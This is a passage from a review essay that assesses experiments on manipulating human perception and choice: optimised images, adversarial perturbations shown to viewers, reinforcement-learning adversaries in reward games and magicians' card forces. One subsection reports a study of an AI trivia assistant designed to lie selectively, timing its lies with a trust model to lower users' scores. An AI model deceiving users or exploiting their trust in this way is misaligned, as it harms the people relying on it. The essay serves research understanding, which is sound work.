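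Chen and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier work with the program NeuroGen, pictures tailored to one person could produce stronger measured responses in some higher visual regions than pictures made for a group or for somebody else. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) explain that NeuroGen generates 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, finds the categories with the best predicted responses, and then refines pictures within them. The search varies what a picture shows and does not have to stay close to an original.

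### A loop with EEG

All the human tests so far used pictures that stayed fixed once they were made. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead revises its pictures while a person is looking at them, using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. The program shows several pictures, scores each by how closely the brain's response resembles a target response, and uses the scores to choose or generate the next ones.

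Most of the tests used a network in place of the person. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the EEG that a picture would evoke and ran the loop on these predictions. The loop started from random pictures and raised the average similarity to the target from 0.60 to 0.85 across models of ten people. The networks' predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.34 with real EEG, though noise in the recordings would have kept even a very good model from scoring much higher. Success on these networks shows that the loop can steer the predictable part of the response, but a real brain's response also has an unpredictable part.

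The live test with EEG feedback also had ten participants. Each memorised a target picture, then looked at a series of other pictures and rated how similar they were to the target. The program used only the EEG to choose the pictures, and the similarity ratings rose over ten rounds. Li and colleagues found that the program's scores correlated with the ratings, but they excluded four of the ten participants from that analysis because of poor recordings. They did not give a numerical threshold for exclusion.

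The program found pictures that resembled one the participants had in memory, which is closer to reading a person's mind than to changing it. The participants gave higher ratings because the pictures really were more similar, so the program did not have to change their judgment.

In a second live task, the goal was to make people feel more positive, and their average rating of their own feelings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program used these ratings as feedback instead of EEG. It learned which pictures people said they liked and showed them similar ones, as a recommendation system might.

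### From a neuron to a decision

To control someone's choice through their neurons, a manipulator would need to know which pattern of activity leads to which choice. Researchers have found such links for some simple judgments. Salzman, Britten and Newsome reported in 1990 that electrically stimulating a monkey's visual cortex influenced its judgments about the direction of motion. They stimulated neurons already known to respond to particular directions, and direction was also what the monkey had to judge.

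IT contains around 10 million neurons, and Gaziv and colleagues cite estimates that their activity varies along at least 1,000 independent dimensions. Suppose a decision depends on one of those dimensions, and the manipulator pushes activity by $2.7\sigma$ in a direction chosen without knowing which one it is. The push would typically move activity along that dimension by only about $0.09\sigma$. If the decision varied by one $\sigma$ from occasion to occasion, this would raise the chance of a particular answer from 50 to about 53 percent. A manipulator who knew the right direction could apply the whole push along it, but finding that direction requires observing choices as well as neurons.

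The perturbations are faint, so a picture can look almost unchanged while some neurons respond to it far more strongly. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same perception, which would explain this. They leave tests of perception and behaviour to future work. Their monkeys received water for keeping their eyes on a dot, regardless of how their neurons responded to the altered photographs.

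## Altered images shown to human viewers

In most experiments on people, researchers alter a photograph with the help of an image network, show it to participants, and ask what they see, without measuring neural activity. This is another transfer attack, so its success depends on how closely the network's responses match a human viewer's.

### A few percentage points

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations using ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the eye. They showed each picture for about 65 milliseconds and then covered it with high-contrast patterns, so viewers made some mistakes even on unaltered photographs. When neither of the two labels was correct, viewers picked the attack's target label significantly more than half of the time. When one label was correct, the perturbations caused additional errors. In 61 of 91 comparisons, a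 viewer was less accurate on these pictures than on pictures with the perturbation turned upside down.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. They estimate that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones.

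In three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, the researchers removed the time limit and reduced the budget from 32 to between 2 and 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, for example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Recognising the omelette didn't help with either choice, so even a faint influence could affect the answer.

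In this experiment, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 56 percent of the time, averaged over the four budgets. At the smallest budget, they chose it 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network not used to design the perturbations. If the perturbations pushed no choices the wrong way, they changed about 4 percent of the human choices that would otherwise have gone against the attacker (2 of the 50 expected by chance in every 100), and about 71 percent of the network's.

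At that budget, the average participant's score was only 0.18 standard deviations above chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 43 percent of participants scored below chance, though the limited number of answers must account for some of that spread. Veerabadran and colleagues say that an effect can be weak on any individual and still be reliable across a population. When they simply asked what a picture showed, people made few errors even at a budget of 16.

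### How many answers to choose from

People can seem more or less like networks depending on the number and kind of answers they can choose from. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 synthetic patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants had to guess whether the network had given each image that label or a random one from the same set. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of them did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human and machine classifications of such images are robustly related.

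They also tried harder versions. When the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, 91 percent of participants beat chance. When all 48 labels were available, 88 percent did. But chance in that version is one match in 48, so someone who matched two pictures would be above it. The share of people who beat chance is therefore weak evidence of how often any of them agreed with the network.

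Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute the conclusion. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across participants and images, and they attribute the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In five experiments, they varied the selection of images, the alternative answers, the attack and the data used to train the network. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom agreed with a label even when several networks had confidently given it to the same image.

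Both sets of results can be right, because people can notice that an orange blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel without ever mistaking it for a bagel. That kind of agreement with the classifier is of little use to a manipulator who needs people to make the mistake. The experiment with pairs of omelettes has the same limitation, since it measures which way people lean when they can't give the obvious answer.

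### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary network with three of the same design that they had trained on attacked images. They used projected gradient descent on each network to alter photographs of animals, without any data from people. Some attacks were untargeted and others targeted.

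The 119 viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and then took as long as they liked to choose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The budget limited the Euclidean length of the change to the picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At a budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers named a category other than the original. When the attack targeted a particular category, about 60 percent of answers named it, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same budget.

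A length of 30 is about a quarter of 130, the typical distance between two photographs in the collection. A change of that length, spread evenly, would shift every pixel value by about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Elsayed and colleagues allowed 32 steps, which permits a length of up to 49 for a picture of this size. Larger changes therefore don't explain the rise from a few percentage points to 90 percent. The experiments also differed in their images, viewing times and answer options, but Gaziv and colleagues held these constant when they compared the networks.

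One possible explanation starts from a proposal, discussed by Veerabadran and colleagues, that ordinary networks may rely on faint patterns that predict the right category in photographs but that people hardly use. An attack on such a network would mostly change those patterns. A network trained on attacked images can't rely on them as heavily, so fooling it requires changing features that also matter to people.

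Of the three networks trained this way, the one trained against changes of length 3 produced the perturbations that affected people most. Those from the network trained against changes of length 10 had a weaker effect, and those from the network trained against changes of length 1 had the weakest.

Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a second copy of the best network, trained from a different random start. People needed a change about twice as large as this copy did to reach the same rate of disruption, a much smaller difference than the earlier experiments suggested. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave much the same results, so the effect did not depend on hurrying the viewers. The targeted attack also worked on starting pictures unlike those in the collection. It succeeded 55 percent of the time with photographs from the internet and social media, and 70 percent of the time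 with random noise.

### What the pooled reports leave out

The 60 percent is an average over pictures and viewers, and some pictures had only two viewers. Such an average can hide differences between people, as in the disease problem, and also differences between pictures.

Someone who wants to fool one particular viewer would need to know whether success depends more on the picture or on the viewer. The manipulator can test many pictures on other people and keep the ones that worked, but such tests are much less useful if success depends mostly on the viewer. Two viewers are too few to show whether a particular picture works on nearly everybody, and Gaziv and colleagues leave open which effects all people share and which vary from person to person.

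Reznik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people's answers depend a good deal on the picture. When two people saw the same generated picture and chose between two answers, they agreed 81.3 percent of the time. Because these pictures were generated, the figure may not hold for altered photographs.

Gaziv and colleagues also corrected the reports for lapses, meaning answers that had nothing to do with the picture. They measured each viewer's lapse rate with pictures of a blue circle or triangle and estimated what that viewer would have answered without lapses. Suppose someone presses a random button on one trial in ten and would otherwise name the target 60 percent of the time. The target then comes up on

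$$0.9\times 0.60+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 0.55$$

of trials. The correction is sensible for studying vision, but a manipulator has to deal with viewers who aren't paying attention, and the uncorrected rate is the one that matters on a given occasion.

### Good classifiers can be poor surrogates

A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures reveals little about its use for influencing people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, found this with handwritten digits. They used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and let two classifiers steer it. One classifier pulled the picture towards, say, a 3 and the other towards a 7. The program adjusted each step to lower

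$$\mathcal{L}=H(p_1,q_1)+H(p_2,q_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the ten digits, $q_1$ puts all the probability on 3, and $q_2$ puts it all on 7. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when a classifier's probabilities match its target.

Viewers then named the digit they saw. For two of the five classifiers, they chose the digit that the classifier pulled towards in almost 60 percent of cases. The figure was about 30 percent for two others and about 20 percent for a simple linear classifier. Yet one of the classifiers at about 30 percent was slightly more accurate on ordinary digits (98.3 percent) than one of those at almost 60 percent (98.2 percent).

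Reznik and colleagues ran a similar contest between networks trained to resist attacks, using more complex pictures. Each of four networks matched viewers' choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The two networks compared on each picture always gave opposite answers, so the rates had to average 50 percent and don't show complete failure. The test could have shown that one network was much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. A network that captured the average viewer's preferences would have scored about 86 percent.

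The same four networks predicted viewers' answers better, at 65 to 72 percent, on pictures they had not been used to design. Optimising against one network evidently finds pictures for which that network in particular mispredicts people's answers, as it did with the models of monkeys' neurons. An attacker can reduce this problem by requiring several networks to agree, as Elsayed and colleagues did. Choosing the most robust network is not a substitute, because Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between resistance to attack and agreement with people among 17 further networks.

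These results mean that a network's confidence in a picture is not enough to predict what a viewer will see. They don't contradict the 60 percent success rate that Gaziv and colleagues reported, because in that experiment no second network was steering the changes in another direction, and every picture stayed within a fixed distance of a photograph.

### Models fitted to one viewer

All of these attacks target people in general. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each visual system may have its own weaknesses, which would stay hidden because it is difficult to target one observer. Reznik and colleagues say that their experiment can't determine whether he is right. Finding such weaknesses would probably require a surrogate for the individual observer, which Wei and colleagues tried to build.

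They showed 400 people pictures that lay between two digits, collected 500 answers from each person, and excluded 154 people who did badly on easy check trials. They first trained their networks further on everyone's answers, which raised accuracy in predicting viewers' choices by about 20 percentage points. Then they trained a separate copy for each of the remaining 246 people, with extra weight on that person's answers, which added about 5 points. Predictions improved for 241 of them and got slightly worse for five.

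Learning about people in general therefore helped about four times as much as learning about the individual. In a version with animal pictures, the gains were smaller, about 4 and 2 points respectively. With the digits, the individual gain came mainly from the most ambiguous pictures, as one would expect, since nearly everyone gives the same answer to a clear digit. Some of what the individual models learned also applied to other people. The participants fell into eight clusters, and a model fitted to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than it predicted people in other clusters.

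A gain of more than five points may be possible. A few hundred answers are a small sample, and Wei and colleagues did not estimate how much of the remaining error came from noise in people's choices, which no model could have predicted.

The researchers then used the models to try to manipulate people's judgments. They had 18 new people each answer about 500 questions in the laboratory and fitted a model to each person's answers. They formed 18 pairs, with each person in two of them. For each pair, they generated about 180 pictures that one person's model classified as one digit and the other person's model classified as another, and showed them to both people.

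Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the two people each chose a different one of the two target digits, regardless of which digit was meant for whom. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher for the tailored pictures than for the first-round pictures, which were not tailored to anyone. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit meant for them was about 12 points higher for the tailored pictures.

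When an untailored, first-round picture split the pair, it should have done so in the intended direction about half of the time by chance, so a gain of 12 points would bring that share to roughly 62 percent. If 30 percent of the tailored pictures split the pair, both people would see the digit meant for them in about 19 percent of cases (0.30 × 0.62), compared with 13.5 percent for the untailored pictures (0.27 × 0.50). Tailoring has a real effect, but it falls far short of controlling what either person sees.

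The task was unusually hard because the same picture had to push two people's judgments in opposite directions. Most of what influences one viewer also influences another, so it doesn't help to separate them. A manipulator with only one target could use these shared influences too. The experiment therefore measures what knowing the individual viewer adds, and probably underestimates how far a tailored picture could shift one person's judgment.

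### Has the picture itself changed?

If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until nearly everyone calls it a cat, it may have become a picture of a cat, in which case nobody has made an error. This problem rarely arises with attacks on classifiers, because people can still see the dog. When the target is a person, it's less clear who should decide what the picture shows.

Elsayed and colleagues treated the answer people give when they have plenty of time as the correct one. Their perturbations generally didn't change that answer, so a different answer after viewing an image for 65 milliseconds was a mistake. This standard can't be used to test whether perturbations fool unhurried viewers, because those viewers' own answers define what is correct. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that such tests would need a better standard than human labels.

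The perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues are more vulnerable to the objection, since they still affected viewers' judgments when people looked for 800 milliseconds instead of 100. Gaziv and colleagues' main defence is that the changes are small compared with the pixel differences between photographs. But pixel differences are a poor measure of content. One extra stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 while leaving most of the pixels unchanged.

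A control condition shows more convincingly that the attack does something more specific than replace one picture with another. Mixing the photographs with a real photograph of the target category, which changed them by the same amount as the attack, didn't make people report the target more often. The attack may still work by adding cat-like features to the dog very efficiently.

Another possible standard is what stood in front of the camera. By that standard, a viewer who concludes from an altered photograph that the animal was a cat is wrong if it was not, however convincing the picture looks. This works for altered photographs but not for the digits of Wei and colleagues, which a program generated to be ambiguous and which have no correct answer.

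The objection is weakest against the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, in which people still named the original category and the effect was a few percentage points. It is strongest where the effect was largest. A manipulator who only wants a particular response may not care whether the viewer is mistaken, but the question is important for a comparison with framing. The two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes, whereas an altered photograph may no longer show the same thing as the original.

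## Trained adversaries that steer repeated choices

The researchers finished altering the photographs before anyone looked at them, so the attack could not respond to what a viewer did. Someone who deals with the same person repeatedly can adjust to that person's choices. Several teams have built programs that do this in a simple game played for cents. One team used the same method, with the same attack budget, on people and on a fixed learning program, and the same rule can score both.

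### Twenty-five rewards on each side

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes the game as the basis for a competition. A player chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player learns whether it earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have earned one. A designer wants the player to choose one option, the target, as often as possible, and decides before each choice which options will give a reward. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the 100 choices.

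Without that quota, the designer could reward every choice of the target and nothing else. Mathematicians have studied attacks on learning programs in that case, where the attacker can alter the payoffs. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) describes attacks that make a program choose the target in nearly all rounds, while the total change to the payoffs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends near-total success to every "no-regret" program, one whose average payoff approaches that of the best single option in the long run. The quota rules out such attacks. It works like a perturbation budget, because the designer can change when the rewards appear but not how many there are.

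There are about $6\times10^{46}$ ways to place the rewards in advance. Dan and Loewenstein tested some on Q-learning, a standard program that estimates each option's payoff from experience and more often picks the one with the higher estimate. When all the target's rewards came at the start and all the other option's came at the end, the program chose the target 55 percent of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64 percent, and a neural network that set each trial's rewards in response to the program's earlier choices raised it to 70 percent. Schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of learning, reached only 52 to 53 percent.

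### An adversary trained on simulated players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program for people. They started with the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. A network of this kind reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, as a summary of what it has read. Here it read each choice and its outcome and predicted the next choice. Training adjusted its parameters $\Theta$ to minimise

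$$L(\Theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t),$$

where $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice person $n$ actually made on trial $t$.

Dezfouli and colleagues then froze this network and used it as a surrogate. They trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. On each simulated trial, the adversary assigned a reward to the target, the other option, both or neither, and it scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. They compared versions of the adversary trained for between 100,000 and 900,000 iterations, far more practice than real players could have provided.

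Finally, they ran the adversary on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The surrogate followed each person's real choices and updated its internal state, which the adversary used to set the next rewards. The surrogate's parameters were the same for everyone, so the adversary adapted to each person only through their history in the game, which the network condensed into ten numbers.

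In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target steadily at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards without much reducing the player's preference. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other option, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player tried the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other option without reward, and the adversary placed a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

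The table includes tests in which Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the adversaries. The last column uses the scoring rule from attacks on classifiers, on the assumption that players would otherwise have chosen each option half the time and that the adversary pushed no choices the wrong way.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen | Other choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | New people | 70% | 40% |
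| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% | 53% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learning | 55.2% | 10% |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% | 47% |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | The same network | 73.8% | 48% |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people | 58.1% | 16% |

### Why the program was hard to steer too

The adversary did only 3.4 percentage points better against Q-learning than against people, although boredom and suspicion don't affect Q-learning. Most of the gap between 70 and 100 percent therefore can't come from anything specific to people. The quota and Q-learning's exploratory choices are more likely causes.

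An invented example shows how these two work together. Q-learning programs commonly choose the target with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_T-Q_N)}},$$

where $Q_T$ and $Q_N$ are the estimated payoffs of the target and the other option, and a larger $\beta$ means less exploration. Suppose the adversary hides every reward on the other option, so that $Q_N$ is 0, and spaces the target's 25 rewards evenly. With $\beta=3$, the program settles at about 73 choices of the target, of which about a third pay. If there were no quota, the adversary could reward every choice of the target, which would raise $Q_T$ to 1 and the rate to 95 percent. With $\beta=10$, the rates would be about 94 percent with the quota and practically 100 percent without it. So the quota costs the adversary a great deal against a program that explores a lot, and much less against one that nearly always takes the better-looking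 option.

Real schedules can improve on even spacing, but they can't hide every reward on the other option. If a player has a 90 percent chance of choosing the target on each trial where the other option carries a reward, the player will still find 2.5 of those 25 rewards on average. At 70 percent, the player will find 7.5. Choice noise therefore produces stray choices, and some of them earn rewards that give the player a reason to choose the other option again.

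The adversary's performance fell by 6.4 points when it moved from the fitted network to real people, but barely fell when it moved from the other network to Q-learning. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also warn that an adversary can push its surrogate into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where the surrogate predicts poorly.

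A model can predict people's choices well in ordinary play and still have this problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) uses a similar two-option game to compare Centaur, a newer model of human choice, with a very simple model that repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. The simple model predicts people's next choices reasonably well, but it doesn't behave like a person when it plays the game by itself. An adversary trained against the simple model would learn nothing useful, because rewards don't affect that model's choices.

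### Two other tests

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an open-loop adversary. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten, but not for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People had made more mistakes on the rare shapes late in the task, so the adversary moved more of them towards the end, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more careful.

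The 139 people who got this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for those who got a random order. If all the extra errors were on the 35 rare shapes, the manipulation raised the error rate on those by about 6 percentage points. Both averages leave out people with 32 or more errors, who may have been the least attentive. The test had no closed-loop version, so it can't show how many more errors the adversary could have caused by reacting to each person's responses.

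The third test was a trust game of ten rounds, with people as investors and the adversary as trustee. Each round, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned a share. One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The first version returned a lot in early rounds, especially to people who had invested little, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that returned random shares, while the second version produced a significantly smaller gap between the players. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation. This game is closer to real exploitation than the others, because the adversary gains what the investor loses. But many people could think of the same strategy,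 so the result is weak evidence of weaknesses that only a trained program could find.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein's competition tested reward schedules on 3,521 people, each of whom faced one schedule. Schedules in the static track fixed all the rewards in advance, while those in the dynamic track could react to the player's choices. Two papers reported the results in 2025, and they seem to disagree about what works best.

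*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a dynamic entry based on the psychological idea that people like regularity. At first every second choice of the target earns a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. Most of the other option's rewards fall on trials when the target is also due to give one, so a player who has worked out the pattern will miss them. The rest come at the very end. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, averaged over two nearly identical versions, and each version significantly beat every other entry in either track.

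Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that designs based on quantitative models shaped behaviour most successfully. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines tendencies such as inertia and exploration. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

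This conclusion probably concerns the static track. The rules provided for two separate contests, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein as an account of the static one. In their comparisons, the best static schedule scored about 64 or 65 percent, about five points below their own. A model-based design could therefore win among fixed schedules while a reactive design based on a psychological principle did better overall.

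Some disagreement remains even within the static track. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers of the winning dynamic entry writes that their best static schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64 percent and did not differ significantly from the track's winner. This is consistent with the university's account if the CATIE schedule beat the intuitive schedules as a group but not the best of them.

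The competition is better evidence about whether reacting to the player helps than about whether models work better than principles. The same designers got about 64 percent with a fixed schedule and about 70 percent with a reactive one, the same gain that Dan and Loewenstein had found in their simulations of Q-learning. Some of that gain may come from the new idea about regularity rather than from reacting, since the static schedules relied on early rewards. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained was both reactive and based on a model, and its 70 percent is almost the same as the pattern-based schedule's 69.8. An elaborate model therefore seems to add little in this game once a design can react, although nobody has compared the two designs on the same group of players.

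### The players behind the average

The rate at which people chose the target varied widely among the 262 who faced the pattern-based schedule, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time, and about as many chose it more than 90 percent of the time.

Independent random variation in each choice can't explain much of this spread. If everybody had a 70 percent chance of choosing the target on every trial, individual rates would have a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points. The rest could come from lasting differences in susceptibility, but the game can also magnify luck. A player who happens to find an early reward on the other option will try it more often, which makes the remaining rewards there harder to hide. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the reverse,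 in which players neglect the other option, so the program can hide more rewards there and give them even less reason to try it. Repeated games with the same people could separate susceptibility from luck, unless the players recognised the pattern.

Because of this spread, the success rate also depends on how success is defined. A manipulator who needs a person to choose the target on one particular trial succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If the aim is only to get the person to choose the target on most trials, the success rate is about 88 percent, assuming the same bell curve, though roughly half of people would do so without manipulation.

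Being steered did not cost players much. Always choosing the target earns exactly 25 rewards, and choosing at random earns 25 on average. Players under this schedule won about that many. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards, and the others averaged 24.6. At one cent per reward, the difference was about three and a half cents.

### An assistant that lies selectively

Players in the reward game have no particular reason to suspect an opponent, but in *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary whose mistakes its targets could see. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, every student divided influence points among the four answers, and the team's score depended on how many points went to the correct one. The team then learned who had been right.

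For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and gave the right answer 75 percent of the time. In the last 15 rounds it used a model of how the students' trust would change to decide when to lie. For 13 teams the model was a small neural network trained on earlier games, and for 12 it was a formula from psychology that calculates trust from the numbers of past successes and failures. When the assistant lied, it agreed with the student who had been right most often so far, provided that this student was wrong in the current round.

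Scores fell significantly under the network-based attack ($p<0.01$) but not under the other ($p=0.12$), and the difference between the attacks was also significant. But an assistant that became less accurate would also have lowered scores, and no team had an assistant that gave as many wrong answers at random times. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the timing of the wrong answers.

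The students adapted to the network-based attack by giving fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues judged that they did so too late to prevent significant harm. As in the reward game, the attack also worked when programs replaced people. Several language models received the same records and divided the points themselves, and their scores fell significantly too.

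These attacks need prompt and unambiguous feedback, because the adversary's model requires information about who was right. Musaffar and colleagues point out that results in real tasks are often delayed or ambiguous, and they consider their attack largely ineffective in real-world settings.

### From cents to habits

Players start the reward game with no reason to prefer one side of the screen. In the random utility model, a push that raises such a player's chance of choosing the target option from 50 to 70 percent would raise it only from about 2 to 7 percent for someone who starts two $\sigma$ against that option. The designer also controls everything the player learns about the two options, whereas a customer or voter can usually ask somebody else.

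Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their standardised effect of 1.16 with a meta-analysis that puts the average effect of everyday nudges at 0.04 after correction for unpublished results. Part of the difference arises because their figure is based on an average over 100 choices, which is much less noisy than a single decision. The standardised effect for one choice in the game would be about 0.43, still ten times the estimate for nudges. They acknowledge that their schedule may be less effective outside the laboratory.

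A trial of a mobile exercise programme gives some idea of how much adapting to people's responses can change an everyday habit. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* compares a version guided by reinforcement learning with fixed and random versions and a control group, among 7,711 participants. In the first month, people with the learning version averaged 6,282 steps a day, 227 more than those with the fixed version, while individuals within each group varied by about 1,900. In the second month the gap shrank to 127 steps. Many participants presumably wanted to walk more, so the programme had cooperation that a manipulator working against someone's wishes would lack.

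## A magician's forced card choice

Few of the manipulations of people described so far work much more than 70 percent of the time. The main exception is the set of altered photographs that led people to give a category other than the original in 90 percent of answers, but the alterations may have changed what the pictures showed. Stage magicians have a more reliable technique called a force, which gets a spectator to end up with a particular card or other item while believing that the choice was free.

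### One visible card

*Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) tested the visual riffle force on students and passers-by in Vancouver. One of the researchers, a professional magician, asked each person to choose a card by glancing at one while he flipped through a deck just below their eye level in about half a second. He kept one card, the target, in view longer than the rest, and it was probably the only card that anyone could see clearly. The targets were the Two of Clubs, the Ten of Clubs and the Ten of Hearts, which earlier tests had found to be neither especially visible nor especially memorable.

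Of 105 people, 103 were counted as naming the target, including the 8 percent who named its twin, the card with the same value and colour. The magician had removed the twin from the deck, so these people had presumably misread the target.

The experiment had no control group that saw an ordinary riffle, but with 52 possible answers, probably no more than about 4 percent of people would have named the target or its twin without the force. If so, the inequalities used for the disease problem imply that the force changed the answers of at least 94 percent of people. This leaves little uncertainty about individuals, because the percentage naming either card is close to 0 without the force and close to 100 with it.

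The 105 people don't include the first person on each of the ten days, whom the researchers treated as practice, or three people with whom the magician made a mechanical error. Because a manipulator's own mistakes count against reliability, those three should be counted as failures, which makes the rate 95 percent. Even if all 13 excluded attempts had failed, the rate would be 87 percent.

Of the 103 people who took the target card, 91 percent said they had felt free to choose any card. The magician asked 61 of them why they had chosen that one. Thirty-two had no reason, 11 said it was the only card they had seen clearly, and 8 said it stood out. Most of the other ten mentioned its bright colour, including some whose card was black.

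Several people said afterwards they had felt nervous or pressured, so some may have named the target to cooperate. People still named the target at a high rate when the magician acted relaxed or dressed casually, and when an assistant asked the questions. Whether people comply or are fooled matters little to a manipulator who can apply the same pressure.

### The same force on a screen

Olson and colleagues also built a computer version. In it, 43 students each completed 28 trials, watching a series of 26 cards and choosing one each time. The target stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students chose the target 30 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent expected by chance. When they missed the target, the card they named was not in the series about 40 percent of the time. They had evidently guessed, misread a card, or picked one of the extra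 cards the program flashed to mask the series.

Olson and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the computer version lacked the social side of a magic trick, or because the timing was wrong. The students didn't learn to resist with practice, although they had no particular reason to try. Among those who hadn't noticed that one card was shown longer, the odds of choosing the target rose by about 4 percent with each trial.

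Students who had noticed chose the target 23 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who had not. This comparison deserves little weight because three students gave answers too ambiguous to classify, and the overall rate could be 30 percent only if those three chose the target more than three-quarters of the time.

### Weaker forces

Other forces are much less reliable. In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician tried two forces on each of 31 people in a shopping mall. His riffle force worked on 14 of them, and his classic force worked on 17. In the classic force, the magician moves the deck so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers just as they take a card.

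In the position force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. Right-handed people tend to take the third card from their left, which is the easiest to reach. In *Forcing you to experience wonder*, Kuhn, Pailhès and Lan found that 60 percent of 60 people in Beijing took that card. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) reports 55 and 48 percent in two experiments with 100 people each. In the second experiment, everyone held a glue stick in the left hand so that they had to use the right, but this didn't make the force more reliable.

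A force by the illusionist Derren Brown uses only words and gestures to steer a spectator towards the three of diamonds. The performer asks the spectator to imagine a card while outlining a diamond with both hands, drawing small 3s in the air and pointing to three places. Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, tested it on 90 people, and 17.8 percent named the three of diamonds. None of 23 people named it after a performance without these cues. In a separate test with 240 people, 15.4 percent named it.

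The last column of the table applies the scoring rule for classifiers, assuming that the force drove nobody away from the target.

| Force | Target chosen | Expected by chance | Other choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riffle, live (Olson and colleagues) | 98% | 4% | 98% |
| Riffle, on a screen (Olson and colleagues) | 30% | 4% | 27% |
| Riffle, live (Shalom and colleagues) | 45% | 2% | 44% |
| Classic force (Shalom and colleagues) | 55% | 2% | 54% |
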